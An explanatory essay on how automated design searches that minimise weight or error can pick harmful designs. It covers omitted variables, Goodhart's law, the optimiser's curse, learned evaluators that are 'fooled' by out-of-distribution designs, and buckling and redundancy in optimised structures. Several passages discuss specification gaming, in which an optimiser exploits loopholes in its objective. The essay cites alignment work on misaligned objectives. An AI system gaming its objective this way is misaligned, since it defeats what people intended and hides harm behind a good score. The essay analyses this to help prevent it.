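# Unintended harms from automated design searches that maximise efficiency or minimise errors

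## What is search-based design, and when is its harm unintended?

In search-based design, a computer generates many candidate designs, scores each one and keeps the best. Engineers use it for car parts, spacecraft structures, batteries and computer chips. Hospitals use it to plan radiotherapy, and school districts use it to route buses. Software companies sell the engineering version as "generative design". *Artificial Intelligence in Generative Design* (Peckham, Raines and colleagues, 2025) includes cutting a structure's mass among the usual goals, and cites three studies with mass savings of more than 40, 50 and 60 percent over human experts' designs.

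Search-based design is also attractive because it is fast. NASA's *Evolved Structures* (2024) compares several designs for one spaceflight bracket. Two human experts spent two days on theirs. The software finished two designs in about an hour, and these were stiffer, stronger and easier to make.

An automated search for something harmless, such as a lighter bracket, can give its best score to a design that hurts people. This can happen even when nobody meant harm and the software worked exactly as specified.

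### The design loop

Suppose an engineer wants the lightest steel bracket that can hold a television on the wall of a waiting room. She marks the bolt holes and the point where the television hangs, then draws 30 straight steel members that could connect them. Each member may be present or absent, and these 30 yes-or-no choices are the design variables, meaning the things the computer can change.

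The search can only find designs that her drawing allows. If she draws only straight steel members, it will never produce a bracket that hangs from a cable. *An Engineer's Answer to Generative Design*, an undated opinion piece, mocks a computer-generated bridge for the Golden Gate because the software could not use cables, the key element of a suspension bridge. Designers also differ in how much freedom they give the computer. *The homogenization method for topology optimization of structures* (2019) distinguishes three methods. Sizing changes a few dimensions, such as thickness. Shape optimisation moves the outer boundary. Topology optimisation searches for where to put material and where to leave it out, so holes can appear or vanish. The television bracket is a small topology optimisation problem.

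Next comes the objective, the number the search tries to make as large or as small as possible. Here it is the weight:

W = ρ (x₁a₁l₁ + x₂a₂l₂ + … + x₃₀a₃₀l₃₀)

In this formula ρ is the density of steel, a and l are the cross-section and length of each member, and x is 1 if the member is present and 0 if it is absent. This objective is useless on its own, because the lightest bracket is one with no members.

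So the engineer adds constraints, which are conditions that every accepted design must meet, whatever its score. *Novelty-Driven Binary Particle Swarm Optimisation for Truss Optimisation Problems* (Assimi, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical set for trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. The truss must include the points that support it and carry the load, it must be stable, and the stress in each bar and the movement of each joint must stay within set limits. The engineer might require the bracket to sag less than two millimetres under a 40-kilogram television.

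Neither the weight formula nor the sag limit accounts for a visitor who grabs the bracket to steady himself. Such a visitor is an omitted variable, something that matters to people but is not part of the objective or the constraints.

The evaluator, which scores each candidate, can be a simulation, a formula, a test suite or a learned model. For the bracket it would be a finite element program, which divides the structure into small pieces and calculates the force and movement in each. Scoring a bracket design takes seconds, but other products take far longer. General Motors simulated more than 300,000 designs for its next electric-car battery before building a cell, which took 300 million hours of processor time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs before building a single cell*), or about 1,000 hours per design.

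Companies therefore train models on engineering data to predict what a full simulation would show. IMPO's *How GM's AI, Virtual Labs Are Rewriting Vehicle Development Playbook* reports that machine learning has cut a roof-crush analysis at General Motors from between 8 and 40 hours to under five minutes. *General Motors Is Cutting Its Development Cycles in Half* reports that a front-end crash run has gone from 15 hours to less than one minute. Engineers can use the time they save to test more designs and more kinds of crash. But a prediction can be wrong where a full simulation would have been right. Such errors are more dangerous in a search than in a single check, because picking the best score favours designs whose errors make them look better than they are (the optimiser's curse). Peckham and colleagues list model accuracy among the main barriers in the field, and IMPO notes that physical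 testing "remains essential".

The last part is the search rule, which determines what to try next. The program proposes a bracket, the evaluator tests it, and the program discards it if it violates a constraint. If the bracket passes and weighs less than the best one so far, it replaces that one, and the program proposes another. The loop ends when time runs out or the weight stops falling, and the lightest bracket that passed is the selected design.

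### Why the computer does not try everything

The obvious search rule is exhaustive search, which tests every possible design. If the evaluator is right, the winner is the best design available, but there can be too many designs to test. Thirty members that may each be present or absent give 2³⁰ designs, or about 1.07 billion. Testing them all would take the computer 34 years at one second each. At five minutes each, roughly the upper limit for the fast roof-crush model, it would take more than 10,000 years. Each extra member doubles the number of designs and the time needed to test them.

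Assimi and colleagues used exhaustive search on truss layouts, but only up to 12 yes-or-no variables, or 4,096 layouts. For a 25-bar truss that symmetry reduces to eight variables, their three best designs weighed 482.6, 483.35 and 484.3 pounds, a spread of less than half a percent. I would not expect people who have to stand under such a truss to care about a difference that small. They might care a great deal about other differences between the three designs, but a search for the lowest weight takes no account of those.

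For anything larger, designers need a method that tests a small fraction of the candidates.

Gradient-based topology optimisation starts by dividing the available space into small elements, each of which must end up solid or empty. As *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains, the program then relaxes the problem by letting each element take any density between 0 and 1. Half-dense steel isn't real, but allowing it lets the program calculate how the score would change if any element became slightly denser. The program adds material where it helps most, removes it where it helps least, and repeats. At the end it rounds every element to solid or empty.

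Integer programming keeps the yes-or-no choices and rules out groups of designs by proof. Suppose the program has found a passing bracket that weighs 2.0 kilograms, and it calculates that any passing bracket containing member 7 must weigh at least 2.1 kilograms. It can then discard all 537 million designs that contain member 7 without testing any of them. If the search runs to the end, it proves that its answer is the best one, but this only works for problems whose physics fits into equations the solver can handle.

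Evolutionary search works on a population of designs. *Data-driven topology design with persistent homology for enhancing population diversity* (2024) describes its three operations: selection keeps the better designs, crossover combines parts of two designs, and mutation makes random changes. The evaluator then scores the new designs, and the cycle repeats. Because the method needs only scores and no gradients, it works with almost any evaluator.

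A design search returns the best design it has found, which may not be the best one possible. In *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization*, Sigmund (2011) reran a published test of an evolutionary method on a small beam of 288 elements. The goal was the lowest compliance, a measure of how much a structure gives under load. The evolutionary method had reached 64.25 after 15,730 evaluations, with the beam's two halves forced to mirror each other. Sigmund's gradient method reached 64.18 after 60 evaluations. When the evolutionary method was free to make the halves different, it finished at 65.79, a worse result, although every mirrored design was still open to it.

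Sigmund chose a problem that favours gradient methods, since gradients for stiffness take almost no computation, and he grants that other methods may help where the score jumps abruptly from one design to the next. Assimi and colleagues work on such a problem, trusses whose bars come in fixed sizes, and report that gradient methods tend to get stuck on designs that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. I see no real conflict between the two, because the right method depends on the problem. Of these methods, only exhaustive search and a completed integer program guarantee the best design.

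The newest approach is to have a language model propose the candidates. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, applies it to processors. Even a toy processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings of ten values each has about 10³⁶ versions (the paper mistakenly prints 10³⁹), while a human team seriously explores perhaps 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation. Sankaralingam's system generates and ranks more than 250 ideas a day, and its evaluators range from rough calculation to detailed simulation. In 165 runs on problems whose published solutions he had hidden from the model, 32 percent of the results matched the known solution and 64 percent were valid alternatives. Unlike with the older methods, nobody has to list the design variables first. A language model asked for a lighter television bracket could suggest a cable, a folded plate, or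 hanging the television from the ceiling. This removes the Golden Gate problem, but the engineer can no longer tell from her own drawing what kinds of design might come back, and her constraints may not cover them.

### General Motors' seat bracket

The best-known product of this kind of search is a seat bracket that General Motors and the software company Autodesk announced in May 2018. The bracket fastens seat belts to seats and seats to the car floor. It was 40 percent lighter and 20 percent stronger than the original, and it replaced eight components with a single 3D-printed piece.

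Additive Manufacturing's *Why GM's Electric Future Is Also an Additive Future* describes the set-up, which follows the loop closely. The team chose the lowest mass as its objective, though it could have aimed for stiffness. The engineers marked "hard points" where there had to be material, such as the attachment to the floor, and "keep-out zones" where there could be none because the seat or the trim was in the way. They specified the static loads at the attachment points, and the software returned about 150 designs. Autodesk's *General Motors* claims that the software evaluates "all possible design permutations", but it can't have done so, because the number of shapes that fit between a seat and a floor is practically endless.

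The engineers did not pick the lightest of the 150 designs. They also considered appearance, ease of manufacture and simulation results, which brought back some of what the objective had left out. This is good practice. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist with three decades in the field, advises designers to look at the designs as well as the scores. In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*, Bentley (2023) writes that the top-scoring design is "quite often" a cheat that exploits some loophole. Human review has limits, though. A seat-belt bracket matters most in a crash, but an Autodesk engineer stationed at General Motors told *Additive Manufacturing* that latticed parts like these are very tricky to put through a crash simulation.

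General Motors' 2018 seat-belt bracket had almost certainly not reached customers by 2025. The announcement, as carried in 3BL Media's *Advanced Software Design Technology Leads GM to Lighter, More Efficient Vehicles*, called it a "proof-of-concept part". *An Engineer's Answer to Generative Design* states that it would never see production, because 3D printing could not make it in the numbers required. The article adds that a load in the reverse direction would have splintered the bracket, but it offers no test of this, so the claim is one engineer's judgement. There is better evidence for the claim about production. General Motors' *Cadillac showcases 3D-printed precision with CELESTIQ* (2025) presents a seat-belt guide loop as the company's "first 3D printed metal safety component", and a printed metal seat-belt bracket in a production car would already have had that title.

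Other parts have got further than the seat bracket. By 2026 General Motors was crediting generative design for an optional bracket that supports the rear hatch of the Chevrolet Corvette, which *General Motors Is Cutting Its Development Cycles in Half* describes as lighter, stiffer and more durable than the original. Still, the seat bracket shows why results in this field need careful reading. It stayed in the workshop, where it could neither injure a driver nor save fuel, so its famous 40 percent figure is evidence of what a search can produce but not of how such parts hold up on the road.

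### What counts as unintended harm

Harm from a design found by automated search is unintended when three things are true. A real person suffers injury or serious loss because of the design. The software and the finished product both worked as specified. And nobody who set up the search or approved its result aimed at the harm or knowingly accepted it.

Suppose the engineer's only load case for the television bracket was a television pulling downwards. A visitor stumbles, grabs the bracket and pushes it sideways. A thin member folds, and the television lands on him. This harm is unintended, and it happens even though the program found the lightest bracket that met every condition it had and the workshop built that bracket correctly.

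The harm would not count as unintended if the story were different. If a supplier tampers with the load figures so that the search favours his own steel, the cause is deliberate misuse. If a bad weld gives way, or a bug makes the evaluator report half the true stress, the cause is a broken component. If the engineer knows that a sideways push could bring the bracket down, works out that a safer one would cost twice as much, and approves the cheap one anyway, she has made a trade-off. Many trade-offs are reasonable, since no bracket survives everything, but she took this risk knowingly. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which a side effect that someone foresaw and did not want is still "unintended".

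Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) make some of the same distinctions in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*. They separate errors in a design from mismatches between the stated objective and what people meant, and both of these from targeted manipulation. Mismatches include cases where a requirement is so obvious that nobody thinks to write it down, and the example of the visitor who grabs the bracket fits this description well. Their argument concerns highly automated systems that mostly do not exist yet, rather than recorded accidents.

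An evaluator that is supposed to check for buckling but miscalculates it is broken. If its specification never included buckling, the evaluator is limited but works as specified, and any harm from that omission counts as unintended. The two cases are easy to confuse, so an investigator has to compare the evaluator with its specification to tell them apart.

Harm is hardest to classify when someone warned the engineer. Suppose a colleague writes to her, "People will grab that thing," and she approves the bracket anyway. Whether the harm was unintended depends on what she believed after the warning. If she agreed that someone would probably get hurt, she accepted the harm, and it falls outside the definition. If she thought the warning far-fetched and forgot about it, the harm was still unintended. The same is true if she added a thicker member that she wrongly thought would solve the problem.

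Calling the harm "unintended" describes what the engineer had in mind and does not clear her of blame for discounting the warning she received. Criminal law similarly distinguishes recklessness, where a person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway, from negligence, where a person should have been aware of it and was not. A careless engineer can owe the injured man just as much compensation as a callous one. The difference matters more for prevention. A better constraint or an extra load case would have helped an engineer who failed to take the risk seriously, but would not have stopped one who understood it and signed off anyway. To tell which she was, investigators usually have to rely on records of how specific the warning was, when it reached her, and whether she ran another test after reading it.

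## Why can a search with a harmless aim choose a harmful design?

The engineer with the television bracket asked for low weight, which is a harmless aim, but her search can still choose a bracket that folds under a visitor's hand. This can happen through omission or selection of error. In omission, the score leaves out something people need, and the search sacrifices it to improve the score. In selection of error, the score covers the right things but contains mistakes, and the search picks a design that looks good because of them. A perfect simulation would not prevent omission, nor would a complete list of everything people care about prevent selection of error.

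### Omission

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a short version of the omission argument in 2014. When an objective depends on only some of a problem's variables, the search will often set the others to extreme values unless constraints limit them. If people care about one of those other variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

Suppose the bracket has a diagonal member whose only use is to resist a sideways push. Its steel adds weight without helping to meet any constraint, so the program improves the score by thinning it. Each gram removed improves the score by the same amount, so the program keeps thinning the diagonal until it is gone. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a similar case, in which a machine rewarded for crossing a room may break the furniture to get across faster.

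A small calculation shows how such a search can look beneficial for a while. An engineer has ten units of steel to split between members that carry the television (x) and members that resist a sideways push (y). People value the design at √x + √y, where the square roots reflect that the first unit of steel in either place matters more than the tenth. The search maximises only √x.

| x | y | Score, √x | Value to people, √x + √y |
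|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to (5, 5) the search helps everyone. The score has risen by 29 percent, people are slightly better off, and an engineer who checked at that point would have good reason to be pleased. But she could predict almost nothing about the next five units from that check. By (7, 3) people have lost all they had gained. At (10, 0) the score is at its highest and people are 28 percent worse off than at the start. The last unit has the worst trade-off, adding 0.16 to the score and taking 0.84 from people.

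Moving steel from the bracing to the members that carry the television helps overall at first but later does harm, because each part benefits less from extra steel the more it already has. At (3, 7) the members that carry the television are short of steel, so moving a little gains 0.29 per unit there and loses only 0.19 per unit in the bracing. At (9, 1) the same move gains 0.17 and loses 0.50. The score includes the gains but not the losses, so it rises all the way.

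Russell qualifies his version of the argument with "often" and "may". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the harm is certain. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C rises whenever any attribute rises. When C(s) = 0, raising one attribute therefore requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person gives a machine an objective that contains only J of the L attributes, and the machine maximises it.

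Their first theorem formalises Russell's argument. If the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum in that state. Lowering it slightly would free some room under the constraint, which the machine could use to increase an attribute that the objective does contain. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been final.

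This theorem does not show that anybody suffers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell comment that the result "may not even be suboptimal", since a floor can be a perfectly tolerable place. Their second theorem deals with harm, and it needs two more conditions:

- For any level of value to the person, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
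- At least one missing attribute must have a floor that is low enough.

Under these conditions, for any level of value, however low, there is a floor that guarantees the machine will end up below that level. This holds whichever attributes the person left out and whichever search method the machine uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the first condition is necessary. Without it, the machine can pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit while the person keeps returning to an acceptable state.

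Ordinary diminishing returns can satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value a person gains from it per unit of the shared resource. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, total value and total resource use are each the sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and each extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

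In the steel example, the value to people cannot fall below 3.16, because √y is never less than zero. Suppose instead that people valued the bracing at ln y, which falls without limit as y approaches zero. The value to people would be 3.00 at (9, 1) but −1.44 at (9.99, 0.01), although the score would hardly change. The search is the same in both versions, but they differ in how bad the omitted variable's worst value is for people. An engineer can ask how bad that value would be in a real product. A bracket with the worst possible finish is only ugly, but one with no sideways strength could drop a television on someone's head.

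Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each attribute has a numerical value, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, the search raises those two to about 7.1 each and pushes the others to zero. The combined value of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total for all four attributes falls from 20 to 14.1. Designers tend to omit attributes they cannot measure, even though people may need them. Revenue is easy to measure, diversity is harder, and well-being is extremely hard.

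### When an incomplete objective does no harm

Every objective is incomplete, but incompleteness is not dangerous by itself. Engineers have long minimised weight, for example, and most of the resulting designs have hurt nobody. The assumptions behind the theorems help to show when an incomplete objective is dangerous.

An omitted variable is safe if it does not compete with the objective for anything. The colour of the bracket uses no steel, so changing it would not help a search for low weight. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute competes with every other, a strong assumption that is often false.

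Some variables left out of the objective improve along with it. A lighter bracket is easier for the fitter to hold above his head, so a search that reduces weight also helps him, although nobody included this benefit in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small enough rise in the score also makes the person better off if the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the machine wastes nothing it gives up. The move from (3, 7) towards (5, 5) is an example. However, the guarantee holds only near the starting point, and a powerful search soon moves beyond that region.

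The third protection is a constraint that stops the search before it does damage. Suppose the engineer requires at least four units of bracing. The search then ends at (6, 4), where people get 4.45, more than the 4.38 they started with. If she requires only one unit, it ends at (9, 1), and people get 4.00. So the constraint helps only if she sets it at a sensible level, which requires knowing roughly how much bracing people need. In the extreme case, the machine must leave every unlisted attribute exactly as it was, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitable score is then a real gain. They concede that it is hard to hold many unlisted attributes constant. Another option is to limit the search itself, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among the works that discuss this.

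A search is therefore more likely to cause harm through an omitted variable when that variable depends on something the objective rewards saving. Efficiency objectives are prone to this because they reward savings of mass, money or time, and much of what protects people requires extra mass, money or time.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four variants according to how the breakdown happens:

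- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some noise. Whoever picks the highest measure also picks high noise.
- **Extremal.** The search moves into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure changes its link with the goal. A developer who uses a map of wind speeds to place many windmills will find that the windmills slow the wind.
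- **Adversarial.** Other people respond to the measure for reasons of their own. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recalls the bounty on rat tails in colonial Hanoi, where rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

Omission fits best under extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtype, model insufficiency, in which someone adopts a simplified measure that works well enough near the starting point, and selection then moves the system away from that point. The score √x is such a measure because it rises together with the value to people only as far as (5, 5).

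When a search selects designs because the evaluator's errors favour them, the problem is regressional as long as the errors are random scatter. It becomes extremal when the search reaches designs for which the evaluator was never accurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the difference matters in practice because statistics offers a standard remedy for the regressional kind, while the extremal kind can bring a sharp change in behaviour with little or no warning. Specification gaming, in which a design meets the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, can exploit either an omission or an error.

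### The optimiser's curse

Suppose now that the engineer has left nothing out, and that her evaluator makes errors but on average rates no design too high or too low. The best-scoring design will still tend to be worse than its score. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006 and showed how large it can be.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write μ for the true value of a design and V for its estimated value, with higher numbers better. Let w be the design with the highest estimate and b the design that is truly best. Then:

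V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the right one holds because w's estimate is at least as high as b's. Both still hold when we average over all the possible errors. The design b is the same whatever the errors are, and its estimate is right on average, so the right-hand term averages zero. The left-hand term, the amount by which the winner's score is too good, must therefore average zero or more.

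We can calculate the size of the effect for n equally good designs whose errors are independent and normally distributed. If F(v) is the chance that one error is below v, the chance that all n are below v is F(v)ⁿ. This is also the chance that the largest error is below v, and it falls as n grows, so the largest error tends to increase. Smith and Winkler calculated the average largest error for up to ten candidates, and the same formula gives the figures for 100 and 1,000. The last column applies these averages to a program that predicts stress with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 percent.

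| Candidates | Winner's score too good by (standard deviations) | With a 5 percent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 percent |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 percent |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13 percent |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16 percent |

For a bracket, 16 percent can be the difference between safe and unsafe. Suppose every one of 1,000 candidates has a true stress of 100 megapascals, and the safe limit is 90. If the engineer checked just one with her 5 percent program, it would have about a 2.3 percent chance of passing wrongly. When she runs all 1,000, the program is just as accurate, but about 23 candidates pass wrongly, and the best has a predicted stress of around 84. If she chooses that one, her report will show it comfortably inside the limit, though its true stress is 11 percent over.

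The same thing happens when the search minimises weight and treats stress only as a constraint. A design that is too light to meet the stress limit passes only if its stress is underestimated, so the lightest design that passes is likely to have an underestimated stress.

Real searches usually overestimate the winner by less than the table suggests, because real candidates differ in quality, and a design that is far better than the rest doesn't need luck to win. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three candidates evenly spaced in quality. When neighbouring candidates are one standard deviation of error apart, the winner's score is too good by 0.54 standard deviations, and the search picks the truly best design 73 percent of the time. When they are three apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. The original 2006 paper had put the first overestimate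 at only 0.22 because of a simulation error.

Shared errors weaken the curse too. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be high or low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is high, and the high one wins. If the estimates are always high or low together, the chance is only 50 percent, and the winner's estimate is right on average. The same program will make much the same error on two brackets that differ in one member, so the curse is weaker among 1,000 similar brackets than among 1,000 whose errors are independent. A shared error can still do harm, because if the program uses the wrong strength for the steel, every bracket it could choose has the same flaw.

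Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the estimate and that the decision may be perfectly good. If all the candidates have errors of the same size, the one with the best score is still the best bet. But an engineer also has to decide whether the chosen bracket is strong enough to hang over a row of chairs, and for that she relies on the estimate itself.

The choice also goes wrong when some estimates are much less certain than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) simulated a charity that ranks 30 projects by the number of lives they would save. The estimates had a typical error of 50 lives for half the projects and 200 for the other half, while the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives in both halves. The highest estimate belonged to one of the uncertain projects 93 percent of the time, and most of those choices were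 wrong. A charity that ignored the uncertain projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average. Design searches may well face a similar mixture, since an evaluator is likely to be less accurate for strange shapes than for familiar ones, which would give the strange shapes a better chance of ranking first by luck.

### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and to combine it with what was known before. This is Bayesian reasoning, in which a prior belief and new data together give a revised belief. For normal distributions and independent errors the rule is simple:

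corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

The number α measures how much to trust the estimate. Suppose brackets of this kind have an average stress of 100 megapascals, and their true stresses and the program's errors both have a standard deviation of 5. Then α is 0.5, and a predicted stress of 80 becomes 90 after correction, because half of the apparent improvement was luck. In the earlier example, all the brackets had the same true stress, so α is zero and every corrected stress is 100, which is the true value.

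If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the correction changes their values but not their ranking. Otherwise, it can change which option ranks first. In titotal's simulation, the correction factor α was 0.8 for well-studied projects and 0.2 for uncertain ones, so an uncertain project needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally. The simulated charity chose correctly between the top well-studied project and the top uncertain one about 75 percent of the time with the correction, up from about 30 percent without it.

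If the prior is right, picking the best estimate after Smith and Winkler's correction introduces no new bias. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which explains their method, objected that the correction only produces a new set of estimates, so picking the best of those should bring the curse back. But while the raw estimates are correct on average for a given set of true values, the corrected ones are correct on average for a given set of raw estimates, which is what the engineer has when she chooses.

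But the prior has to be right, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get it. The engineer must know the average and spread of the true stresses, but she sees only predictions, whose spread combines real differences with errors. If the predictions have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 50, 25 could come from real differences and 25 from errors, or 40 and 10. α is 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. She can separate the two only if she knows how large the errors are, for example because her company built and measured enough of its earlier designs. She also has to know how correlated the errors are, because a correction that assumes independent errors will be too severe if they are correlated. titotal concludes that the correction works perfectly in a toy model but is very hard to get right in practice, and that a bad correction can make matters worse.

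The distribution of errors in the measure also matters, because a search for the best score selects from the extremes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps occur more often.

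A rare evaluation error can make a longer search choose a worse design. Suppose that one bracket in 1,000 is useless but triggers a fault in the evaluator's method that gives it an unbeatable score. A search will choose such a bracket if its candidates include one. The chance of this is about 1 percent with ten candidates, 63 percent with 1,000, and more than 99.99 percent with 10,000. With normal errors, a longer search still tends to find better designs, although they are not as good as they look.

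### Evaluators that learn from data

A learned evaluator can be very accurate on designs like the ones it was trained on, but nothing restricts a search to such designs.

Manheim and Garrabrant mention the case of fitting too simple a curve to data from a narrow range. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the true quality of a part is 10t − t², where t is a dimension between 0 and 10. The best part has t = 5 and a quality of 25. All the earlier parts had t between 0 and 2, where the formula is almost a straight line. A simple evaluator trained on those parts would learn roughly 8t + 0.67. Its error on any part in that range is at most 0.67, on a scale that goes up to 16, so it would pass a test on more parts of the same kind. A search that maximises the evaluator's score would choose t = 10, where the predicted quality is about 81 but the true quality is zero.

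The Bayesian correction does little to prevent this failure, which does not depend on luck. An engineer who measured the errors on parts with t between 0 and 2 would find a typical error of 0.3 and a typical difference between parts of 4.6. α would then be 0.996, and the correction would lower the prediction only from about 81 to about 80. Her mistake would be to assume that the errors at t = 10 resemble those she measured, when nobody has ever built a part of that size.

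With one dimension, she could plot the curve and see the problem. Real designs have hundreds or thousands of variables, and most combinations of them are nonsense. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study this situation. "Offline" means that the designer has a fixed set of past designs with their measured scores and cannot test new ones during the search, perhaps because each test means making a protein or building a robot. She trains a neural network on the set and then improves a design by repeated small steps in whatever direction raises the network's prediction:

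next design = current design + step size × gradient of the predicted score

Workable designs occupy a small region of the space of all possible inputs. The network was trained on no examples from outside that region, and its predictions there can be far too high. The search follows the gradient towards high predictions whether or not they are correct, so it tends to leave the region and end at a design that, as Trabucco and colleagues put it, "fools" the network. That design may be poor or not valid at all.

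They tested whether an evaluator that avoids such overestimates leads to better designs. During training, they ran 50 of these uphill steps from known designs to find the inputs that a search would exploit. They then trained the network to give those inputs lower scores while keeping its scores up for designs in the data. Finally, they ran a 50-step search from the best known design, guided by the retrained network. They compared the method with earlier ones on seven tasks, including protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials, and it gave the best result on four. Overall, it beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16, and by 1.3 on a task with many variables.

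These results support the diagnosis, since the method mainly changed how the evaluator rated unfamiliar designs. They don't show how large the original problem was, because most of the earlier methods already had some protection against it. Comparing the new method with them therefore understates the harm from an unprotected search. On three of the seven tasks, another method did at least as well as the new one. The experiment measured the quality of designs on benchmark tasks, so it is evidence about how searches fail in the laboratory, not about injuries.

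By 2025 and 2026, learned evaluators were in use well beyond benchmarks, as General Motors' crash models show. The theory had changed much less. Both Gelman and titotal, writing in 2026, still present Bayesian adjustment of the kind Smith and Winkler proposed as a remedy for the optimiser's curse, and neither reports that it has become routine. Gelman notes that a 2007 paper he co-wrote on the same problem had been cited three times in almost 20 years. titotal found barely any discussion of the curse among organisations that rank charitable projects, apart from GiveWell, which does not correct for it explicitly. For engineering, the most useful evidence would be a record comparing how selected designs performed in physical tests with what the evaluator predicted. General Motors' figures measure the time saved in crash analysis, so they do not show how closely a winning design's test results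 match its score.

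## Why can the most efficient structure be the most fragile?

Engineers have known since at least the 1970s that a structure can become more fragile as it becomes more efficient. Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2025) write in *A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design* that optimised structures typically lack robustness, and that a collision, a blast or corrosion may cause a collapse far larger than the initial damage. Most of this fragility arises because a search for low weight scores a design on how it carries the listed loads in its perfect, undamaged shape. Steel that would help only with a crooked column, an unexpected push or a broken bar adds weight without improving the score.

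### Compliance, buckling and redundancy

Compliance is the force on a structure multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves in the direction of the force. If a television pulls its bracket down with 400 newtons and the bracket sags by 2 millimetres, the compliance is 0.8 joules. (Some definitions halve this figure.) A lower compliance means a stiffer structure, but only for that load. A search that minimises the bracket's compliance under the television's weight can leave its compliance very high for a sideways push.

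Buckling is sudden sideways bending under compression. If you press the ends of a plastic ruler together, it stays straight up to a certain force and then bows out, even though that force is far too small to crush the plastic. The load at which a slender column buckles is inversely proportional to the square of its unsupported length, so removing a brace at the column's midpoint reduces the load it can carry to about a quarter.

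Thin shells such as tank walls buckle too. Bushnell (1981), in *Buckling of Shells*, explains that a thin wall resists compression along its surface far more strongly than bending, so it can store a lot of energy in compression while hardly moving. If that energy can turn into bending, the wall may fail dramatically, because it has to bend a long way to absorb the energy.

No real part has exactly the shape on the drawing. Imperfection sensitivity is how sharply the load a structure can carry falls when its shape is slightly wrong. Compressed columns and flat plates usually keep carrying their load after they buckle, so small flaws weaken them only slightly as long as the material stays elastic. But thin cylinders under an end load and thin spheres under outside pressure lose strength as soon as they start to buckle, and a small dent can make them collapse well below the load calculated for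 the perfect shape.

Redundancy is the ability of a damaged structure to shift the load from its broken parts to the remaining ones, which need spare strength to carry it. Suppose a heavy lamp hangs from two steel rods, each just thick enough to hold half its weight. Together they use no more steel than a single rod would, but if one snaps, the other is under twice its permitted stress. The second rod provides redundancy only if each rod can hold the lamp alone, which takes twice as much steel.

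### Failure modes that coincide

In *Dangers of Structural Optimization* (1974), the engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt argued that optimisation tends to make a structure's different types of failure occur at the same load, which makes the structure very sensitive to imperfections.

A steel panel made of a thin sheet with ribs welded to it can buckle as a whole, ribs included, or only in the sheet between the ribs. Suppose the whole panel would buckle at 100 tonnes and the sheet at 150. The sheet's extra strength doesn't help the panel carry more, so a search for low weight removes steel from the sheet until both kinds of buckling happen at about the same load. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) explains that such a panel stays stable after it buckles if the two buckling loads are far apart, but if they are close, the two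 kinds of buckling interact and the buckled panel becomes highly unstable.

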